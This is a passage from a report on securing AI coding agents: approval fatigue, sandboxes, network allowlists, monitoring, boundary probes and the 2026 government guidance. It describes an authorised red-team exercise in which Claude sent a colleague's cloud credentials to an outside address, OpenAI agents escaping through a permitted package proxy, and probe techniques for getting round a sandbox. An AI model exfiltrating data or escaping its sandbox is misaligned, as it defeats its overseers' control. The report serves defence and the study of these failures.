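Anthropic also had an outside firm hire 1,053 professional testers for what they knew only as a coding study. Partway through each session, the firm replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% among testers who had already answered 50 or more prompts. Auto mode, in which a classifier rather than the developer reviews each action, blocked 89% of the same commands.

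The fall from 17% to 5% is good evidence of fatigue, but the low starting point is harder to interpret because the testers were working in a practice environment, where a bad command couldn't destroy anything they cared about. Developers may be more careful with their own machines. Anthropic published the result to explain why it was making auto mode the default, and it doesn't say how many harmless commands the classifier blocked in the same test.

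Reviews of finished code show a similar drift. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews of agents' pull requests. As they gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and they wrote 22% fewer comments on specific lines. Over the same period, approval of human-written pull requests in the same repositories fell, and the agents' changes did not get smaller. Experienced reviewers may have learned which changes are safe, so the study shows less scrutiny but not necessarily worse decisions.

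Besides causing fatigue, many prompts don't contain enough information for even a careful person to decide. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that user review contributed to 105. In 80 of those, users had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files.

For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 practitioners and surveyed another 115. Participants weighed an action's risk, its fit with the task, and the environment, but scrutinised actions less under time pressure. The researchers warn tool makers not to treat repeated approval as a stable preference, since it may only reflect fatigue. Many harnesses offer a "don't ask again" button, so a single approval given out of fatigue can become a permanent rule.

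Writing the rules in advance may not solve the problem either. Salerno and colleagues cite an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of agent actions. Policies that participants wrote blocked fewer unauthorised actions than asking them to approve or reject each action, or letting a model decide.

Many developers respond to approval prompts by turning them off. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users of Claude Code had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without asking. Anthropic adds that 5% allow any command and another 43% allow programs such as Python, which is nearly as permissive because Python can run anything. A quarter of interactive sessions start with all prompts disabled. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) describes the same habits among Codex users at OpenAI, including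 one who had permanently approved a command that starts a second, unrestricted Codex. A strict approval policy can therefore protect a company less than a looser one that developers keep switched on.

### The case for a firm boundary

Anthropic argues that a team can relax its oversight of an agent if a sandbox tightly limits what the agent can reach. If the agent can reach only one project folder and a few domains, there is little reason to make developers approve each command, so on this view the sandbox saves them time.

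The companies' own figures support the argument. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) reports that sandboxing cut permission prompts by 84% in internal use. Haugland reports that Cursor's sandboxed agents stop 40% less often than unsandboxed ones. In an illustrative sample of 10,000 Codex actions at OpenAI, Trębacz and colleagues counted 9,280 that stayed inside the sandbox and 720 that would have needed approval. These figures can't be compared because they measure different things, and none of the companies gives enough detail about its method for anyone to check them.

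At OpenAI's rate, an agent that takes 500 actions a day would interrupt its developer 36 times. To reduce these interruptions, OpenAI leaves the requests to Codex's auto-review mode. In the same sample, the automatic reviewer approved 713 of the 720 requests and rejected 7. The agent found a safer way to continue after four of the rejections and stopped to ask after the other three. At that rate, it would interrupt the developer about once every seven working days. Most of that reduction comes from the reviewer, which can make mistakes, rather than from the boundary.

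A firm boundary also protects people when a permission prompt can't. During an authorised exercise in February 2026, a researcher at Anthropic tricked a colleague into pasting a malicious request into Claude Code. Claude sent the colleague's cloud credentials to an outside address in 24 of 25 attempts. Because the request came from the user, there were no grounds for the model or a permission prompt to flag it as suspicious. Anthropic concludes that only limits on file access and outgoing traffic would have stopped the attack.

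Boundary-Bench didn't measure the benefit, so it doesn't contradict this case. Its agents ran without approval prompts, and its baseline was an unsupervised agent with full rights, which few companies would accept. If the realistic alternative is an agent that stops to ask for approval dozens of times a day, a small increase in model cost is easy to justify. For the 50 tasks whose reference solutions still worked, the increase was about 14%, and saving a few minutes of a developer's time would be worth many times the extra cost. For the other 32 tasks, the benefit of fewer prompts would have to be weighed against a much lower chance of success.

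None of these companies or researchers ran a controlled trial of how sandboxes or network limits affect developers' productivity. The nearest figure is Anthropic's report that business customers who adopted auto mode produce about 25% more pull requests. But auto mode changes who approves actions, not what the network allows, and the increase may reflect keen users adopting it first. Asking developers whether they feel faster would not settle the question either, because Salerno and colleagues cite a study by Becker and others in which AI tools slowed down experienced developers who believed they had sped up.

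### When the boundary doesn't fit the work

*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) points out that a sandbox can replace approval only if somebody has configured it correctly. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls sandboxing safe but high-maintenance, because each new capability needs its own settings.

Blocked websites are the most common obstacle. Haugland reports that Cursor's sandboxed agents most often stop to ask for internet access. Codex keeps the network off in its default sandbox, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, and the code editor Zed also blocks network requests by default. On a laptop, the developer can usually approve a new domain in seconds. At a company with a central allowlist, the request has to go to a security team, and an agent that needs an unlisted site overnight will either wait until morning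 or spend the time on a workaround. None of these companies says how long such requests take, but a team could easily measure this from its own tickets.

Running tools in a virtual machine can also break logins, which is less obvious. Many command-line tools open a browser for the login and then wait for the result on a port of the same machine. If the tool runs in a virtual machine and the browser runs on the laptop, the result never arrives unless someone has forwarded the laptop's port to the virtual machine. The company's login page must also be on the allowlist. Brokers that hold the keys can block legitimate work too. In the web version of Claude Code, a proxy lets the agent push only to the branch chosen for the session, so a job that needs a second branch fails until someone changes the settings.

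An agent inside a boundary may also lose access to the database, test server or other tools that the developer has running on the laptop. Anthropic had this problem with Claude Cowork, its agent for general office work, which originally ran entirely inside a virtual machine. Some tool servers needed to talk to programs on the host, such as a local database, and others broke when the virtual machine was updated, so Anthropic moved these servers out. It also moved out the agent's main loop, because any failure at start-up had made the whole product unusable. Code that the agent writes still runs inside the virtual machine. Anthropic gave up some isolation to make the product more reliable, since the tool servers now have the same access as any other program the user installs.

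The same isolation kept customers' security software from monitoring Cowork's virtual machine for malicious activity, because the whole machine appeared as a single process. Anthropic lets administrators collect event logs afterwards, but acknowledges that this is not live monitoring. A team that adopts virtual machines may therefore have to pay for monitoring both on the host and inside them.

Sandboxes also break. In May 2026, people on Cursor's user forum reported failed name lookups, network settings that seemed to have no effect, and a sandbox that would not start on a new version of macOS. The posts don't show how common these faults are, but each fault gave a developer a reason to turn the sandbox off.

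### Time lost to false alarms

In the earlier example of a million tool calls a week, a false alarm rate of 0.1% produced a thousand false alerts, which took analysts 84 hours to review. Developers lose time too, because the logs often can't show what they asked the agent to do, and analysts sometimes have to ask them. If analysts dismiss nine in ten of the false alerts themselves and ask a developer about the rest, the hundred ten-minute conversations take about 17 hours of developers' time a week, in addition to any work that stopped while an agent was paused.

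An automatic reviewer can also raise false alarms by refusing requests it should accept. Trębacz and colleagues found that Codex's reviewer accepted 99.1% of the requests that users had approved. If people approve nearly everything, some of the remaining 0.9% were probably correct refusals, so it is hard to tell how many were mistakes.

Anthropic reports that about 10% of sessions at Gusto, a payroll company that uses auto mode, include a refusal. It takes this as a sign that the classifier is useful without slowing legitimate tasks, but the figure alone isn't enough to show that because it doesn't separate refusals of dangerous actions from refusals of harmless ones. Mistaken refusals can also lead to more interruptions, since Claude Code returns to asking the developer about each action after three refusals in a row or twenty in a session. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI reports how much time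 developers spend on mistaken refusals.

### What session recording reveals about staff

Investigators need the developer's request to make sense of an odd command, but logging those requests also records personal information about the developer. A trajectory contains questions in the person's own words, wrong turns, and whatever they pasted in. People ask an agent things they would be embarrassed to ask a colleague, which makes a trajectory much more personal than a security log of the websites somebody visited.

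| Record | What it can settle | What it reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Commands and file paths without prompts, as in Elastic's hooks | Which agent ran a command, and when | Working hours, projects and how much each person uses the agent |
| Transcripts on the developer's machine, as in Codex's auto-review mode | The request behind an action, if someone retrieves the file | Little to colleagues until the company collects the files |
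| Full trajectories sent to a central reviewer, as in OpenAI's internal monitoring | The request behind an action, for every monitored session | Everything the developer typed, to anyone who can open a flagged session |

Keeping transcripts only on the developer's machine, the default that OpenAI describes for auto-review, protects privacy best but security least. An agent running under the developer's account may be able to alter or delete the transcripts, and nobody will notice a problem until they have another reason to look.

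Central recording tempts companies to use the data for purposes other than security. The counts that help an analyst find an unusual session could also help a manager rank staff by output or see who starts late. If developers suspect this, some will move to personal accounts or unapproved tools, where the company has no record of their work. A written rule that limits the records to security work would help, but only if the system also prevents managers from opening them.

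Consent protects employees less than it protects customers, because employees can seldom refuse the monitoring that comes with the job. By contrast, when Anthropic compared manual approval with auto mode in real sessions, it used only accounts whose owners had agreed to let it analyse their data.

The false alarm rate affects privacy as well as workload. When a reviewer model screens every session and people see only the flagged ones, each false alarm exposes an innocent person's work to a colleague.

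## Which controls suit which work, and how can a team check that they hold?

An agent that corrects spelling in a public manual and an agent that hunts for flaws in banking software need different controls. A team can choose controls for each kind of job by asking what the agent can read, whose text it reads, and what it could change or reach.

### Three questions about the job

How much harm a leak would do depends on everything the agent can read, including files the task doesn't need.

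Whose text the agent reads determines how easily an outsider can hijack it. Packages count as well as issue comments and web pages.

What the agent can change or reach determines how much harm it can do, with or without an attacker. This includes more than the outward channel in Willison's trifecta, such as deleting files and publishing a bad release. It also includes anything a permitted service can reach on the agent's behalf, as with OpenAI's package proxy.

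The right controls depend on the job, so one company may need several settings. An agent that upgrades a library in a private repository reads release notes written by strangers, then downloads and runs their code. It needs access to a package registry, and the team should assume that some of what it reads may be hostile. An agent that renames a function throughout the same repository reads the same private code but needs no outside text. If the libraries are already installed, it needs access only to its model and the code host, and the team can block everything else without hindering the task.

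When one risk is low, a team can loosen the controls on others. For example, an agent with no private files or keys can browse most of the web from a disposable machine, because a hijacker would gain little from it. The team should still block internal addresses so that a hijacker can't use the machine to attack the company.

### Three cases

The cases below are a lone developer who maintains a public software library, a company with private code and internal services such as test databases, and a laboratory that tests whether models can break into systems when the models' usual safeguards are off.

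| | Lone developer, public code | Company, private code and internal services | Laboratory, models with strong hacking skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the agent can read | Public code, plus any keys left within reach | Private code and some internal data | Material made for the test |
| Whose text it reads | Any stranger's issues, patches and packages | Colleagues' text, packages and web pages | Mostly the laboratory's own |
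| What it could change or reach | Releases that other people install | Internal services and, through merged code, production | Any system it can break into |
| Placement | A microVM on the laptop, with one project folder | One virtual machine per task, in a segment with no route to production | Single-use virtual machines, in a segment that holds only the test |
| Allowlist | Model provider, code host and public registries | Model provider, code host and package proxy, with exceptions for each project | Test targets only, with packages installed beforehand |
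| Credentials | A key to one repository, held by a broker, and no publishing key | Short-lived keys for each task, held by a broker | None that work outside the test, plus decoy keys |
| Monitoring | A log of destinations, and a review of every change | System events, harness records and network logs, with rules that combine them | The same records, plus live AI review of every run |
| Authority to stop | The developer, plus limits on time and spending | Whoever is on security duty | Duty staff at all hours, plus an automatic pause |

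A lone developer mainly needs to protect one laptop, and running the agent in a microVM does that. A company's agents share a network with other machines, so the company needs rules in the network as well as around each machine. An AI laboratory can't rely on a shared kernel for isolation, because its models may be able to exploit one, as OpenAI's did when they escaped from the package proxy's container. Using a new machine for each run also prevents agents from leaving tools or notes for the next run.

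The lone developer can use a long allowlist with little risk, because the code is already public and the sandbox holds no keys worth stealing. With the same list, a company's agent could push private code to a stranger's account on the code host. The company therefore needs a shorter list, and traffic inspection that allows writes only to its own repositories. For the laboratory, every permitted service is a possible target. Its harness can contact the model from outside the sandbox, so the sandbox doesn't need a route to the model provider. Loading packages in advance takes staff time and makes the test less realistic, since a real attacker could download more tools.

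**Credentials.** An attacker who hijacks the lone developer's agent would most want to publish a poisoned release to the library's users. The developer should therefore publish by hand, with a key that the agent can't use. A company's agents need more keys, so it matters more that the keys expire quickly. The laboratory's agents need no real keys, so the laboratory can give them decoys. If anyone uses a decoy key outside the test, an agent has probably got out.

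A lone developer has nobody to monitor a stream of alerts, so a short log and a careful review of each change work better. A company has too many sessions to review this way, but it may have analysts and enough data to tune its monitoring rules. A laboratory that provokes dangerous behaviour on purpose needs to notice it within minutes. Full recording is also easier to justify there, because test runs don't contain employees' private questions.

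A developer working alone may be asleep while the agent runs, so the agent needs time and spending limits that stop it automatically. In a company, the person on duty can pause a job without getting approval first. A laboratory has to be able to stop a job at any hour, because an escaped model can reach other organisations overnight.

### A trial at the University of Cambridge

The University of Cambridge's *Isolating agentic AI coding tools with Docker Sandboxes* describes a trial in the university's DevOps division, which builds and runs software services. The division labels the page provisional and does not present the set-up as an agreed standard. Its engineers' machines usually hold cloud credentials, SSH keys and GitLab tokens, and can reach infrastructure that affects production. The risk is therefore similar to that of the company in the table, although here the agent runs on an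 engineer's own machine.

The engineers run agents such as Claude Code in Docker Sandboxes' microVMs. The agent can open the project's working folder and any other folder the engineer adds, optionally as read-only. Each microVM has its own Docker service, so an agent can build containers without gaining control of Docker on the host.

A new sandbox starts on a network profile called Balanced, which permits common development services and blocks everything else. If a project's tests try to download sample data from a site outside this profile, the download fails, and the engineer can run `sbx policy log` to see which request Docker blocked and why. If the project needs the site, the engineer can permit it with `sbx policy allow network`, followed by the domain.

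The division prefers to record such permissions in a kit, a small settings file stored beside the project's code. Permission for a new domain then applies to that project, and a colleague can question it in the merge request (GitLab's name for a pull request). Permissions added by command would build up on one engineer's machine, where nobody else could see them.

This is a good way to keep an allowlist accurate, but it depends on someone reading the file in time. An agent that can write to the project folder may also be able to edit the kit, so the engineer should check it before starting the next sandbox as well as before merging. The Docker Sandboxes flaw that exposed real keys also involved kits, so a team that copies this set-up needs version 0.55.0 or later. The division explains its reasoning and shows how the method works, but it gives no figures on blocked requests, lost time or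 attacks, so the trial doesn't show how effective the method is.

### Introducing an allowlist in five steps

A team should start its allowlist by recording traffic, because a list written from memory will miss domains, such as the second one from which pip downloads files. For about two weeks, agents work through the proxy with logging on and blocking off. The network is open during this time, so the team should choose jobs whose code and keys matter least. The team can also check build scripts for the sites a job needs. Davidovich and colleagues read the official solution to each benchmark task and found that 36 of the 89 tasks required at least one outside site.

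The next step is to draft the list of allowed domains. The log shows which sites the agents used, which may differ from the sites they needed. Someone should note beside each domain which projects need it, whether strangers can upload to it, and whether it fetches material from elsewhere. Domains that most projects need go on a shared list, and the rest go on the lists of the individual projects that need them. Borrowing a ready-made list, as Boundary-Bench did, is quicker but permits far more domains.

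The team then **enforces the list on one group**, preferably one that does ordinary work and reports problems promptly. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Signals Directorate and five partner agencies, recommends widening agents' access and autonomy in phases, and withdrawing them if evaluation shows failures. Two useful measures are the number of jobs that fail after a refusal and how long each request for a new domain waits. The total number of refusals is misleading because a few jobs can produce most of them. In Boundary-Bench, five tasks accounted for half of all blocked actions.

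Before other teams join, the company should assign an owner for exceptions, with a deputy and a promised response time. Without an owner, requests go unanswered and developers switch the sandbox off, or people add domains that nobody checks. Each exception needs a project, a reason and an end date. An agent may propose one, but neither the agent nor the developer who wants the domain should approve it.

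Every few months, the owner should compare the allowlist with the proxy's log and **remove unused entries**. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that an outdated allowlist can give agents more access than anyone intended. If a forgotten domain's registration lapses, a stranger can buy it and inherit the permission. Removal will occasionally break a job that runs once a year, but the owner can restore the entry in minutes, and keeping the route closed for the rest of the year is worth the interruption.

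### Testing the boundary before each run

A correct policy only works if the machine applies it. Boundary-Bench runs probes, which are short automatic tests, in every new sandbox before the agent starts. Davidovich and colleagues use three kinds of probe. The last column gives examples for the company in the table.

| Kind of probe | What Boundary-Bench tries | Examples for a company's agent workspace |
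|---|---|---|
| Direct | Actions that the policy forbids | Open an unlisted site, or connect to the production database |
| Adversarial | Ways around the policy, such as nested shells, numeric addresses, other ports and child processes | Look up an unlisted name through DNS, or request a key from the cloud metadata service |
| Enablement | Actions that the policy permits | Install a small package, or push a test branch |

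If a required probe fails, Boundary-Bench discards the sandbox and builds another. If it can't apply a restriction at all, it doesn't start the run. The agent therefore never starts with only some of the restrictions in place, and set-up faults don't count against its score. The probes also delete their temporary files, so the agent finds no trace of them.

Without enablement probes, which check that permitted connections work, a team can mistake a broken network for a secure one. If the proxy has crashed, every forbidden connection fails and every direct probe passes, but the agent can't work. An impatient developer may then turn off the restrictions to get it going.

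A direct probe can also pass when the filter isn't working, because the connection will fail anyway if the outside test site is down. The team should use its own test server, confirm from outside the boundary that the server is up, and check that the sandbox gets the proxy's refusal rather than a timeout.

A direct probe would have caught the open network in Anthropic's tests, but probably not the unknown flaw in OpenAI's rebuilt package proxy. Probes check whether the rules are in force, but not whether a permitted service can withstand an attack. Finding that out requires a skilled tester with time to explore, and the answer changes as models improve.

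Rules can also fail after a run starts, as when Docker Sandboxes lost its ICMP block after a restart. The team should repeat the probes after any restart and at intervals during multi-day runs. It should also test monitoring by opening a decoy key inside the sandbox, timing how long the alert takes to reach a person, and checking that this person can pause the run.

### A strength scale from 0 to 4

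Probes show whether a control works today, but not how hard it would be to remove. The Agent Sandbox Taxonomy, a community project published in March 2026 and still under review, grades controls on that difficulty. The chief executive of Coder describes the taxonomy in a TechRadar column, *The AI escape is a red herring*. Coder sells development workspaces, so it has an interest in how buyers compare them.

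| Strength | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No enforcement | An agent with the developer's full rights |
| 1 | The program can ignore the control | A proxy setting in the program's environment |
| 2 | The program can't get around the control from inside, but an operator could reconfigure it | An egress proxy that the agent can't change |
| 3 | The kernel enforces the control, and nothing can undo it once it is on | Sandlock's use of Landlock and seccomp |
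| 4 | The protected thing isn't in the sandbox at all | A key held by a credential broker, or a microVM with no network card |

The taxonomy applies this scale separately to seven layers: separation from the host, limits on computing resources, files, network, credentials, permitted actions, and records. A second score, from 0 to 3, measures how finely each control can distinguish between cases. A sandbox addresses data theft only if its file, network and credential layers all score at least 2.

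A developer's sandbox might have kernel-enforced file rules (scored 3), a credential broker (4) and a proxy setting that programs can ignore (1). It fails the test despite an average score of about 2.7, because a malicious program can bypass the proxy. A firewall rule that forces all traffic through the proxy raises the network score to 2, and the sandbox then passes. The scale is useful for finding a weak layer like this.

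No product in the project's list covers all seven layers well, so the taxonomy recommends combining products and using the best score at each layer. This works only if the product with the best score covers the same programs as the others. A sandbox around an agent's shell commands may score 3 for files, but it does not protect against a malicious editor extension that runs outside the sandbox.

A high network score can also mislead. Tracekit Box's microVM scores 4 because it has no network card, but its traffic leaves through a proxy on the host, and the score doesn't measure what that proxy can reach. OpenAI's network boundary, which scores 2, blocked direct connections, but the agents escaped through a service it permitted. The column blames the escape on the weaker kind of enforcement, but a stronger filter that permitted the same service would also have let them out.

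The project has scored 26 products, but the column's author acknowledges that nearly all the scores come from documentation rather than tests. The project supplies a probe that teams can run on their own sandboxes. The author also identifies two gaps: the taxonomy has no layer for stopping an agent that gets out, and it scores the quality of records but not how quickly an alert reaches a person. A team that uses the scale has to address both gaps separately.

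### Guidance for organisations that adopt agents

Governments issued two relevant documents in 2026. CISA (2026), the US National Security Agency (NSA) and partners in Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom released the first, guidance on careful adoption, on 1 May. It covers all kinds of agents, from customer-service assistants to software updaters.

For segmentation, the agencies recommend isolating agents to limit the damage from a failure, putting high-risk agents in separate domains, and giving agents no write access to logs. Their advice on monitoring is more detailed. They recommend watching an agent's internal steps as well as its inputs and outputs, recording changes in identity and privileges, and using rules or behavioural baselines that can trigger an alert or a pause. They also recommend several independent monitoring systems that check an agent's reports against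 system logs, and human review of any request to delete a log.

The agencies list network egress among the actions that may need a person's approval, alongside system resets and the deletion of critical records. This is hard to apply literally to coding agents, because one package installation can involve dozens of connections. It makes more sense to require approval for new destinations and use the allowlist for the rest.

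The agencies also say that organisations should use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Many companies already let agents work on their most valuable code. For them, the advice is most useful as a starting point. They could begin with code whose loss or leak would do little harm, and move to more valuable code once the controls have held for a while.

### The ten practices of October 2026

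On 16 October, the US standards institute NIST, the NSA and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), which sets out ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI. The news site CyberScoop calls the practices the federal government's most detailed guidance on securing sandboxes for model tests (Johnson, 2026, *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*).

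Four of the ten practices deal mainly with segmentation and monitoring. The details of practices 3, 4 and 7 come from a lawyers' summary, *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, in the National Law Review.

| Practice | Measures for segmentation and monitoring |
|---|---|
| 1. Technical controls | Minimum access, single-use machines, no unintended communication between agents, a strict allowlist where possible, and a monitored gateway for the traffic that remains |
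| 3. Monitoring | A defined boundary for each agent, records from the model, harness, host and network, and canaries (decoys that raise an alarm when an agent touches them) |
| 4. Secure monitors | Monitors and logs that agents can't reach, and trial attacks on the monitors themselves |
| 7. Recovery | Proof that monitors, logs, allowlists and shutdown controls work before agents restart |

The other six practices cover staff readiness, evidence, shutdown, and notice to victims, the government and the public. Under the readiness practice, work should start or resume only if senior leaders accept the risk, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. The shutdown practice also covers a monitor that fails or has been tampered with, so an agent shouldn't carry on unobserved.

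Several measures closely match the summer's failures. The limit on communication between agents would cover OpenAI's message board, and the call for clear instructions on scope would cover Anthropic's test prompt. Under Practice 1, developers should also expect agents to frequently find and exploit misconfigurations. This assumption is stricter than the one most companies make about their own staff, but it is right for a model with strong hacking skills. However, the agencies offer no tests of how well any of the measures work, and the phrase "where possible" allows a laboratory to go without an allowlist if it decides that one isn't possible.

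*NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a TechRadar column by an executive at the security company Mitiga, criticises the agencies for two omissions. They define a control incident as one where nobody instructed the agent to misbehave, which excludes prompt injection. Their list of things to monitor also leaves out identity, meaning the accounts, tokens and permissions through which an agent acts.

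The exclusion of prompt injection affects what counts as an incident, but it matters less for choosing controls, because an allowlist or a single-use machine limits a hijacked agent just as it limits a disobedient one. The point about identity is stronger, though it comes from a company that sells security services. When an agent logs in to a code host or cloud account, that service keeps its own record, which the agent can't easily alter. A company can cover this gap by following the May guidance, which includes monitoring identity and privilege changes.

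Lawyers writing in the National Law Review expect the October practices to become a benchmark for judging whether a company acted reasonably, though they are voluntary. They also advise companies to reconcile the practices with privacy duties before an incident, because preserving full agent records can conflict with a duty to keep less personal data. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that NIST plans to adapt its main incident-response guide to AI and to examine whether its log management guidance also needs to change.
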